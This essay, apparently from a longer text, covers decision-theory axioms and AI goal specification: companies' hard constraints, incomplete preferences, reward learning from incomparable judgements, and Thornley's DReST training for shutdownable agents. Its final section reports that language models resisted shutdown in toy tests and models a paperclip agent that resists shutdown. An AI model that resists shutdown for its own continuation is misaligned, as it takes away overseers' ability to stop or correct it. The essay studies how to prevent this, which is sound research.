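AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and these contain both prohibitions and priorities. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes considerations for the company's model, Claude, to weigh in "holistic judgments", but it also lists some things Claude "should never do". Anthropic calls these "hard constraints" and uses them for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. Fortune (2026) gives the example of never providing meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic says bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that people or models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. In the version online in late November 2026, the constitution is still the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, although some specialised models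 don't fully fit it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "red-line principles". One is that OpenAI's models should never be used to facilitate critical and high-severity harms, such as crimes against humanity. Some of the principles bind the company as well as the model. For instance, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

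Neither company states its rules as preferences over lotteries, so which axiom a rule breaks depends on how one interprets "never". If it means that even the smallest chance of helping with an attack outweighs any benefit, the rule violates continuity. If any such chance makes an answer unacceptable and its other merits then stop counting, the rule also violates independence. A model that followed either reading literally would refuse to teach chemistry, because even a correct answer to a student has some minute chance of helping an attacker.

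These rules are more naturally read as prohibitions on acts. A model can always decline to write an answer that it recognises as meaningful help with a weapon, so a bounded reward with a large enough penalty can have the right optimal policies. The difficulty is then in recognising such answers. When the model is unsure whether a request comes from an attacker, or whether an answer would help one, the rule again has to cover answers that only have some probability of helping an attacker.

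Language models raise a further problem for literal readings. They choose their words at random from a distribution that normally gives every continuation some probability, so the chance of a forbidden answer can be extremely small but not zero. The zero-tolerance goal would rule out every such model, and the priority goal would leave no best one, since a developer could always improve on a model by making the chance slightly smaller. A finite penalty doesn't have this problem, because a model with a small enough chance scores almost as well as a model with none.

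Weighing the companies' priorities holistically is compatible with all four axioms if the weights stay the same from one lottery to another, because a consideration that usually dominates can still have a finite rate of exchange with the others. OpenAI's *chain of command*, which governs how a model should prioritise and reconcile instructions from different sources, looks more like a strict order. If a lower-ranked instruction counted only between options that tied on every higher-ranked one, the order would violate continuity, and a tiny difference on a higher-ranked instruction would decide the choice. But OpenAI describes the chain of command as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. On that reading, it settles which goal the model should pursue before the model compares any lotteries, and that goal may satisfy all four axioms.

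## Objectives that cannot be compared

A strict priority resolves every conflict between two objectives in favour of the same one. Some designers would rather leave the conflict unresolved. For example, the goal of having an office robot keep the place both tidy and quiet breaks completeness if its designers think a tidy, noisy day and an untidy, quiet day are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good either.

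### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose the designer scores each day for tidiness and for quiet. One lottery over days is at least as good as another exactly when its average score is at least as high on both scales. Day A scores 3 for tidiness and 1 for quiet, and day B scores 1 for tidiness and 3 for quiet, so neither is at least as good as the other.

A and B are incomparable under this goal, not equally good. If two days are equally good, a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other. Let A+ be a day that scores (3.1, 1.1). It beats A on both scales, so if A and B were equally good, transitivity would make A+ better than B. But B is still quieter than A+, and the goal doesn't rank the two.

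Bowling and colleagues draw the same distinction when they state the completeness axiom. The axiom allows someone to be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but it rules out having no preference at all, not even indifference, between justice and mercy, an example they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable values. A person with a talent for both law and music may rank neither career above the other, and a slightly higher salary as a lawyer need not settle the choice. Raz also argued that refusing some comparisons is part of having certain values, so that someone who would name a price for a friendship has misunderstood what friendship is.

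*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies a similar argument by Isaiah Berlin to AI. If liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, there are no correct weights for a designer to discover, however much data they collect. The designer therefore has to choose any weights that go into a reward.

A sceptic can reply that one career is better but the person doesn't know which, and that a small raise doesn't settle the question because the difference they are unsure about is large. Chang objects that the same pattern arises even when people are unlikely to be ignorant of which option is better. People usually know which of two drinks they enjoy more, yet someone may like neither coffee nor tea better and still not prefer a slightly more fragrant coffee to the tea.

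John Broome suggested in 1997 that incomparability comes from vagueness. "Better than" may have a blurred boundary, as "bald" does, so that for some pairs it is neither true nor false that one is better.

Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. Mozart and Michelangelo are both great artists, and neither is clearly more creative. Suppose a terrible sculptor, plainly less creative than Mozart, improves in tiny steps until they match Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny step could make a sculptor who was comparable with Mozart incomparable with him. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although the small-improvement test shows that they are not equal.

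The two-scale goal violates Chang's premise. A day that scores (1, 1) is worse than B, but raising its tidiness by 0.1 makes the two incomparable. If the premise is right, the two-scale rule is too crude a model of how people compare values.

If objectives seem incomparable only because the designer doesn't know which utility is correct, the designer can average over the candidates to get an ordinary expected utility, which satisfies the axioms. Completeness still fails under vagueness or parity, because for some pairs of lotteries neither is definitely at least as good as the other.

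### A set of utilities instead of one

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a version of utility theory for such preferences, using a single utility function u. If lottery A is better than lottery B, A has the higher expected utility, and if they are equally good, their expected utilities are equal. The reverse inferences can fail because A and B may not be comparable. For the robot, u can be the sum of the two scores.

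The function doesn't determine the preference, though. The sums for A, B and A+ are 4, 4 and 4.2. A+ exceeds both A and B by 0.2, so we can't tell from the sums that A+ is better than A but incomparable with B. Aumann also corrected one of the theory's theorems in 1964. It was false as stated, but it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

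To recover the preference itself takes a set of utilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave conditions under which there is a set U such that

$$A \succsim B \iff E_A[u] \ge E_B[u] \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

This is a *multi-utility representation*. The robot's goal has one with two utilities, tidiness and quiet. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had foreseen something similar. They wrote in their book that a theory without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the theory.

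The theorem assumes transitivity, weak independence and continuity. Under the continuity axiom, if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the matching lottery in a second sequence, the limit of the first sequence must be at least as good as the limit of the second. Dubra and colleagues show that the converse of weak independence follows from this axiom and weak independence, so the theorem doesn't need to assume it separately.

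With finitely many trajectories, the theorem has a geometric explanation. By independence, whether A is at least as good as B depends only on the change in probabilities from B to A. A change is acceptable if A is at least as good as B, and independence also implies that any positive combination of acceptable changes is acceptable. The acceptable changes form a cone, which includes its boundary by the continuity axiom. Every such cone is the set of changes on the "good" side of every flat surface in some collection. Each surface corresponds to a linear function of the probabilities, which is an expected utility. If the preference is complete and not everything is tied, one surface is enough, and the theorem reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

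The set U is not unique. The designer could add "tidiness plus twice quiet" as a third utility without changing any comparison, because a lottery that does at least as well as another on both scales also does at least as well on their weighted sum. Dubra and colleagues prove that sets representing the same preferences can differ only by such weighted sums, added constants, and limits of the resulting functions.

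### Which continuity axiom survives

The two-scale goal satisfies independence for the same reason a strict priority does. But it violates completeness and the break-even form of continuity, which is the form the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses.

A day that scores (3, 3) is better than one that scores (2, 1), which is better than one that scores (0, 0). A mixture that gives the best day with probability p and the worst otherwise averages (3p, 3p). The mixture is better than (2, 1) when p is at least 2/3 and worse when p is at most 1/3. In between, the goal doesn't rank them. Both ranges include their endpoints, so there is no sudden jump, but there is also no break-even point, because the mixture would be as good as (2, 1) only if 3p equaled both 2 and 1.

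It may seem that a designer could give up completeness and keep every other reasonable axiom, as long as continuity takes a form that doesn't require break-even points. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proves that this is impossible for two standard forms of continuity:

- The closed form requires that the mixing probabilities at which a mixture is at least as good as some fixed lottery include the endpoints of their range.
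- The open form requires that if A is better than B, mixing a small enough chance of any third lottery into A leaves it better than B.

Suppose there are finitely many trajectories, and a preference over lotteries on them is transitive, satisfies independence and ranks at least one lottery strictly above another. Then any two of closed continuity, open continuity and completeness imply the third. An incomplete goal of this kind can therefore satisfy at most one of the two forms of continuity.

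The robot's goal satisfies the closed form of continuity but not the open form. (3, 2) is better than (3, 1), but adding even a small chance of (0, 0) to (3, 2) lowers the average tidiness below 3 and makes the resulting lottery incomparable to (3, 1). The designer could instead require a better lottery to score strictly higher on both scales. Then (3, 2) is no longer better than (3, 1), and the open form holds. The closed form now fails, however, because (3 + ε, 2) is better than (3, 1) for every positive ε but not when ε is zero.

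McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extend the theorem to infinitely many trajectories and call it an impossibility result. They also study a weaker open form, in which the third lottery must be worse than B. Combined with the closed form, the open form still allows some incomplete goals, but only those that divide the lotteries into groups and rank every lottery within a group, without comparing lotteries from different groups. The robot's goal isn't one of these, because (3, 3) beats both A and B even though A and B are incomparable.

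McCarthy and Mikkola point out that both forms of continuity express the plausible idea that no difference in value is infinitely small, and that accepting this idea in full requires accepting completeness, which is much more controversial. They mention several possible responses, including treating the theorem as a new argument for completeness or even as an argument against independence. A designer has less at stake, because the two versions of the robot's goal disagree only when lotteries score exactly the same on one scale.

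### Weights that match the behaviour

No reward, with or without memory, can fully recover an incomplete goal. If the goal leaves A and B incomparable, a reward still has to rank one above the other or make them tie. If they tie, it ranks A+, an improved version of A, above B, even if the goal leaves those two incomparable as well.

Acceptable behaviour is much easier to obtain. An incomplete goal may not rank any policy above all the others, so it is natural to require that the agent choose an *undominated* policy, one that no available policy beats. Suppose the designer gives each scale a positive weight and uses the weighted sum as the reward. If one policy beats another under the goal, it also has the higher weighted sum, so a policy that maximises the sum is undominated. This holds in every environment, so the designer can choose the weights without knowing the environment. A variance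 penalty or a tail average is harder to handle in this respect because the right reward changes with the environment.

In a known environment, varying the weights can also produce every acceptable policy. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that in a finite environment with randomised policies allowed, the policies that maximise some positive weighted sum are exactly the undominated ones. The pairs of average scores that randomised policies can achieve form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. At any undominated point, a straight line can be drawn touching the region's edge with the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

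This result depends on randomising. Suppose the robot has three fixed routines, which score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). None beats another on both scales. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced routine is worth 1.5, but one of the other two is always worth at least 2, so no weights select the balanced one. If the robot can toss a coin to choose between the first two routines, it averages (2, 2), which beats the balanced routine on both scales.

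Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find the same structure for long-run averages. They assume that under any fixed policy the system eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Each corner of the region then comes from a policy that never randomises, and neighbouring corners differ in what the agent does in only one state. With K objectives, the agent can reach any undominated point by mixing at most K such policies.

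The designer can't always use the weights to single out one undominated option. Suppose the robot can choose A, B or any random mixture of the two. An even mixture scores (2, 2) on average and is undominated, but it is optimal only when the weights are equal, and then A, B and every other mixture are optimal too. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each scale. With equal weights, it selects only (2, 2). But this score depends on the worse of two averages, like max–min fairness, so it violates independence and is no longer an expected reward.

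Positive weights can also miss acceptable policies when the options are continuous. Suppose the robot picks a speed v between 0 and 1 and scores v for tidiness and 1 − v² for quiet. Standing still is undominated, because any movement makes noise. But if quiet has weight 1 and tidiness has weight w, the best speed is w/2, which is zero only if tidiness has zero weight. A robot with that weighting is indifferent, in another office, between a tidy day and an untidy one that are equally quiet.

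*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) shows that the problem comes from the choice between the two forms of continuity. Suppose better lotteries must score strictly higher on every utility. Then, if the agent can mix its options and some technical conditions hold, maximising each utility in a suitable set separately finds exactly the undominated lotteries. Evren compares such an agent to a person with several possible selves, any of whom might make the choice. Under the form of continuity used by Dubra and colleagues, the agent is more like a committee. A member who cares only about tidiness has no objection to (3, 1) when (3, 2) is available, but the committee would reject it.

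### From A+ to B to A

Suppose the robot is about to have day A+, and a trader offers B in exchange for it. The goal doesn't rank B below A+, so the robot may accept. The trader then offers A in exchange for B, and the robot may accept again. It now has A, which is worse than A+ on both scales.

In the money pump against a variance penalty, the robot has no good alternative to paying, given how it expects to act later. The money pump against incomplete preferences shows only that the robot might lose, since it could have refused either trade. Anyone who argues for completeness on this basis has to claim that a rational agent's preferences should not even permit such a loss.

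The usual reply is that the robot can remember what it has turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it gave up earlier. After exchanging A+ for B, the robot would refuse A, so it could end the day with A+ or B but never with A.

In his argument for completeness, Gustafsson rules out this reply by assuming decision-tree separability, which says that only options the agent can still reach should affect its choice. A+ is out of reach by the second trade, so it should not affect that choice. The dispute over independence also involves this assumption, but rejecting it has a smaller drawback here. A robot with a variance penalty that keeps to its plan has to leave a can it would now prefer to pick up. The robot that refuses A has no preference between A and B, so it can take A+ into account without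 acting against a preference.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives a formal rule for agents that look ahead. An agent following it considers whole plans, rules out any that another available plan beats, and follows one of the remaining plans at each later choice. This avoids the pump without making A and B comparable.

Memory therefore protects the agent from the trader, but it doesn't restore a scalar reward that expresses the goal.

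### Whether the gaps close

An agent can avoid every such trade and still do worse on average than it needs to. Suppose a coin flip determines the robot's options. After heads it chooses between A+ and B, and after tails between A and B.

| After heads | After tails | Average tidiness | Average quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | 3.05 | 1.05 |
| A+ | B | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| B | A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | B | 1.00 | 3.00 |

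The policy that picks B after heads and A after tails is worse on both scales than the policy that does the reverse. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the robot doesn't turn down anything better than what it takes in either case. To avoid this, the robot has to compare whole policies before the coin lands. If it picks an undominated one, the result about randomised policies implies that its policy is optimal for some positive weights on the two scales. Its behaviour in this environment then looks like that of an agent with complete preferences.

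John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion by modelling an incomplete agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that such a committee can avoid exploitation without a single utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members would want to give up their vetoes. Suppose the next offer is equally likely to add 3 to tidiness and subtract 1 from quiet, or to add 3 to quiet and subtract 1 from tidiness. With vetoes, the committee refuses both offers. If the members agree in advance to accept either one, each gains 1 on average. An agreement that leaves no such gains available makes the committee act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' objectives.

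In *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2014), Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend a principle that would resist this pressure. They argue that an option is permissible if the agent is certain that its result won't be worse than the alternative's. By this standard, the robot may choose B after heads and A after tails. B isn't worse than A+, and A isn't worse than B, so the robot does no worse than it would have under the reverse policy, whichever way the coin lands.

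The principle conflicts with ranking lotteries by their average scores. It compares results state by state, whereas a goal over lotteries depends only on how likely each trajectory is. Anyone who accepts the principle must give up part of the framework in which the four axioms apply, as well as completeness. A designer who runs the robot for many days has a good reason to rank by average scores instead, since the reverse policy will almost certainly make the office both tidier and quieter over the year.

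Even so, the goal stays incomplete when the robot acts as if it had weights in a single environment. The robot can use one set of weights in one office and another set elsewhere, and the goal still ranks neither A nor B higher. Planning for all the offices at once, with known probabilities for each, gives the robot a reason to use the same weights everywhere. Whether a capable agent would complete its own preferences in this way matters to Thornley's proposal for agents that lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

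### Rankings that never settle

Policies can also be incomparable when the goal is complete. Under the rule of Bowling and colleagues, one policy counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good from some point onwards. On endless runs, two policies may keep overtaking each other, so neither meets this condition.

Suppose the goal is to collect as many cans as possible, without discounting. Policy X collects one can on the first day and two cans on every later odd-numbered day. Policy Y collects two cans on every even-numbered day.

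| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total under X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total under Y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

X leads after every odd day and Y after every even day, so neither policy is eventually at least as good. The goal satisfies all four axioms for finite histories, yet it leaves these two policies unranked. The small-improvement test shows that they aren't tied. An X that collected an extra tenth of a can on the first day would beat the original X at every horizon but would still keep falling behind Y.

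Expressing the goal as a reward doesn't make X and Y comparable. Bowling and colleagues apply the same "eventually at least as good" rule to total reward, so a reward of one unit per can reproduces the goal exactly. An undiscounted reward can therefore fail to rank some pairs of policies even when preferences over finite histories are complete.

Other ways of judging endless runs can compare X and Y, but they give different results. X is worth (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) cans more than Y under any discount factor γ below 1, because its first can comes earlier. The two tie under the long-run average, at one can a day.

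A policy that changes over time may also have no long-run average. Suppose a robot works for one day, rests for two, works for four, rests for eight and so on, collecting one can each working day. Its average number of cans per day keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, while the average for a robot that works every other day settles at 1/2. Luo and Pappas score each policy by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning. This ranks the steady robot higher, but using the highest level instead would reverse the ranking.

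### Reward models fitted to incomplete judgements

Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers or trajectories. The standard *Bradley–Terry* model gives each option a reward r and assumes that a person chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The model treats an even split as a sign that two options have equal rewards. Suppose judges choose A+ over A 90 percent of the time, because it is better on both scales. When they must choose between B and either of the other two, they pick at random. No three rewards fit these judgements, since A+ and A would both have to equal B but differ from each other. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit is a compromise:

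| Comparison | Judges | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model adds two preferences that the judges did not hold and weakens the only one they did. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will always choose A+ over B, although the judges had no view on which was better.

The invented preferences also depend on which pairs the developer asks people to compare. If nobody compares A+ with B, the model treats A and B as equal and predicts that 90 percent of people would choose A+ over B. If nobody compares A with B, it treats A+ and B as equal and predicts that 90 percent would choose B over A.

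*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry reward can represent a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the example, going from A+ to A to B and back gives ln 9 + 0 + 0, or about 2.2 rather than zero. The paper studies people with limited attention, whose choices can fail the condition for reasons other than incomparable values. When no exact representation exists, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compare and how often, as well as on their preferences. The paper also shows that the fitted reward can reverse the order of two items even when the majority in every pairwise comparison agrees with the true ranking.

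The errors are hard to detect from forced choices alone. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal what people value in a hard choice, because people have no preference to record. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because they rely on forced choices that oversimplify human judgement, particularly when options are incomparable.

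One remedy is to let people report that they can't decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that developers usually discard such cases. They propose a method in which a judge can prefer either trajectory, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. Their model learns a utility with several dimensions, and incomparability becomes more likely as the difference between two trajectories varies more across those dimensions. It is therefore most likely when one trajectory is better on some objectives and worse on others.

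The model predicts that judges will call A and B incomparable 78 percent of the time if conflict sensitivity is set to 1, the score for equivalence is set to 1, and judges have no extra tendency to report incomparability. Replacing A with A+ barely changes this figure, as the small-improvement test requires.

Allowing for incomparable objectives makes learning harder. When the objectives conflict, "incomparable" should be the most likely label, regardless of which objective favours which trajectory. When the utilities are equal, "equivalent" should be more likely. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the limiting behaviour they require has a convex loss for every label. Training may therefore end at a solution that isn't the best one, and their error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink to zero. The developer must also know the number of objectives,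 since finding the smallest number that explains a finite set of comparisons is NP-hard. A judge may also answer "incomparable" because the question was confusing, and the model would wrongly treat that answer as a conflict of values.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, suggest that letting people report indecision can make learning faster as well as more faithful to their preferences. They model a person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of decision rules. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers may have no settled answer because two strong priorities conflict. In simulations, people resolved such conflicts at random, with a bias or by a strict priority, while the learner assumed an ordinary choice model. The learner lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a modest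 amount on others. It needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even if the reports didn't separate conflict from indifference.

Some priorities cannot be detected from people's comparisons, whatever labels people can use. For example, a person may want a rule not to harm one group disproportionately, but whether a single decision is fair in this sense depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases cannot even reveal that the most extreme priorities of this kind exist. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

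## Agents trained not to rank trajectories of different lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can always switch them off. Most goals give a capable agent some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more by running for longer, and a few give it a reason to cause shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent tests in which leading language models resisted shutdown in toy settings. Thornley presented incomplete preferences as a remedy in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) and gives the full argument in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025).

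### Preferences within a single length

An agent that satisfies the condition *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST) has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the time until shutdown.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

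Indifference between runs of different lengths would not reliably keep an agent from delaying shutdown. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long run with one coin each. If someone adds a second coin to the long run, transitivity makes the agent prefer the long run, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. Since longer runs usually offer more coins, exact ties would be rare. An agent that satisfies POST still chooses at random between the short and long runs after the second coin is added. It prefers the long run with two coins to the long run with one, but ranks neither against the short run. Its preferences are therefore incomplete by the small-improvement test for incomparability.

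A trajectory's length depends only on when the shutdown signal arrives. If being hit by a car doesn't change when a robot receives the signal, the trajectories with and without the accident have the same length, so the robot can still prefer the one without the accident.

### From trajectories to the chance of shutdown

Thornley argues that choosing at random between lengths would not make such an agent resist shutdown half of the time, because a deployed agent never faces a choice between two certain lengths. Whatever it does, shutdown might come early or late, and a competent agent gives each possibility some probability. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then *same-length lotteries*, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

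The argument first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries of the same length. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) derive this extension from three more assumptions. The first, which covers lotteries with no lengths in common, is that an agent has a preference between two lotteries only if it has a preference between some possible trajectory of one and some possible trajectory of the other. The other two cover lotteries that share only some lengths, such as a sure $3 in a short run and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of $2 in a short run and a 1/3 chance of $5 in a long one. The sure $3 may seem better, but they construct six lotteries in which the same reasoning favours each over the next and the last over the first. To avoid this cycle, the agent must have no preference in any such case.

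For the next step, Thornley assumes that if a competent agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it won't pay to shift probability among them. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel towards one of them. If you did, you could have got the same shift for nothing by choosing that flavour more often on days when you were free to choose.

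Together these conditions imply *neutrality*, which means that the agent always chooses one same-length lottery over another if it is at least as good given each length and better given at least one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

In Thornley's example, a badly trained agent cares only about making paperclips:

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
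|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that resists shutdown makes one fewer paperclip at the first step, but is much more likely to reach a second step. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because it then makes 1 paperclip rather than 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late.

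The conclusion applies whenever resisting leaves the agent worse off in this sense. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

### Completeness returns and independence fails

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn \$1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and \$3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley adds a rule for comparing utilities across lengths. The agent's preferences within each length l satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so they have a utility function $u_l$. The trainer fixes the relative scales of these functions by making the agent indifferent between suitable mixtures of short and long runs. With transitivity and a limited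 form of independence, the agent then ranks same-length lotteries by

$$V(A) = \sum_{l} E_A[\,u_l \mid \text{length } l\,].$$

If a dollar counts equally at both trajectory lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley compares this agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still make long-term plans but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive.

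This score ranks every pair of same-length lotteries. Thornley points out that if deployment offers only such pairs, the agent's preferences there are complete. The agent's lack of preferences between trajectories of different lengths matters in training, where it leads the agent to learn to ignore the probabilities of the lengths.

Independence is the axiom that fails in deployment. Thornley shows this with three lotteries over money. X pays \$1 in a one-step run with probability 0.8 and \$6 in a two-step run otherwise. Y pays \$1 in a one-step run with probability 0.2 and \$5 in a two-step run otherwise. X is better, because both pay \$1 in short runs and X pays more in long ones. Now mix each evenly with Z, a two-step run that pays \$1 for certain. Long runs average only \$1.83 in the mixture with X, because most of them come from Z, compared with \$2.78 in the mixture with Y. The mixture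 with Y is therefore better, which reverses the original order and violates even weak independence.

These agents still satisfy continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, all three have the same set of possible lengths, and so does every mixture of A and C. As the probability of A in the mixture increases from 0 to 1, the mixture's score changes continuously from C's score to A's, so some mixture has the same score as B.

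The failure of independence limits what a reward can do even in one environment. Suppose one plan gives short runs worth 10 with probability 0.9 and long runs worth 0 otherwise, while another gives long runs worth 10 with probability 0.9 and short runs worth 0 otherwise. Each plan scores 10, the sum of its average utilities for short and long runs. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the plans, both lengths average 9, so the mixture scores 18. As with the limit on complaints, no reward can make this mixture optimal without making both plans optimal too. A trainer could obtain the score by dividing each run's utility by the probability of its length under the current policy, but the result is not an ordinary reward because it changes with the policy.

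### A reward for variety

To train an agent to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes in identical environments, with no way to tell which episode it is in. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the largest total value of coins that the agent could collect in a run of this length. If all lengths had come up equally often, each would have occurred (i − 1)/k times by now. The exponent therefore measures how far this length is ahead of its even share, and the reward shrinks as the lead grows.

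Take two lengths, two episodes and λ = 0.9, and suppose the agent always collects the best coins for its length, so that c/m adds up to 1. The first episode earns 1. The second earns $0.9^{1/2} \approx 0.949$ if it repeats the first length and $0.9^{-1/2} \approx 1.054$ if it doesn't. An agent that picks the short length with probability p repeats itself with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so its expected total is

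$$2.054 - 0.105\,\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big].$$

Setting p = 1/2 minimizes the bracket and gives 2.001, while always choosing the same length gives 1.949. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one episode, every optimal policy chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

A reward for single episodes could not achieve this, because always choosing the short length would also be optimal. DReST succeeds because it treats the whole series of episodes as one trajectory, like the year-long cleaning contract. It is an ordinary history-dependent reward over whole series in a given environment, and the goal it expresses satisfies all four axioms, including completeness. The goal appears incomplete when one looks at a single episode.

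Hiding the memory from the agent is essential because an agent that could see N would alternate between lengths and earn 2.054, choosing deterministically in each episode.

Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same in every environment, however many coins each contains. One could therefore describe the trained agent as having complete preferences that depend on what is available, with an exact tie between the best runs of each length. The evidence for incompleteness is that no fixed complete ranking fits the agent's choices across environments. It chooses randomly between a short run with one coin and a long run, whether the long run has one coin or two, but it always takes a long run with two coins over a long run with one.

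### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. The grid has a button that delays the end of the episode. They measured the agents' *usefulness* and *neutrality*. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's distribution over lengths. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each with equal probability.

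In the main grid, episodes lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best reachable coin was worth 2 in a four-step episode and 3 in an eight-step one. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, averaging 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. Ten DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. Both groups took about the same number of episodes to learn to collect coins, and results were similar in eight other grids.

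Developers usually won't know m for a complex task, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving it out of the formula. With one coin's value fixed at 1, Neutrality stayed above 0.5 (roughly the level of an 89–11 split) as long as the other coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. So a rough estimate of m may be enough.

These experiments trained a separate agent for each grid. Cullen and colleagues asked whether the behaviour carries over to new grids, using neural networks and two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 variants of designs that the agents had never seen:

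| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher usefulness of the DReST agents was a surprise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids. With PPO, the ordinary agents scored higher than the DReST agents on the training grids (0.947 against 0.886).

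*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this measure scores usefulness relative to the length the agent chooses. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 4, a perfectly useful and neutral agent averages 3 coins, while an agent that always presses the button gets 4. Cullen and colleagues chose the measure because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer long runs. They have not yet tested whether these agents are useful in the everyday sense.

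### A language model and its overseer

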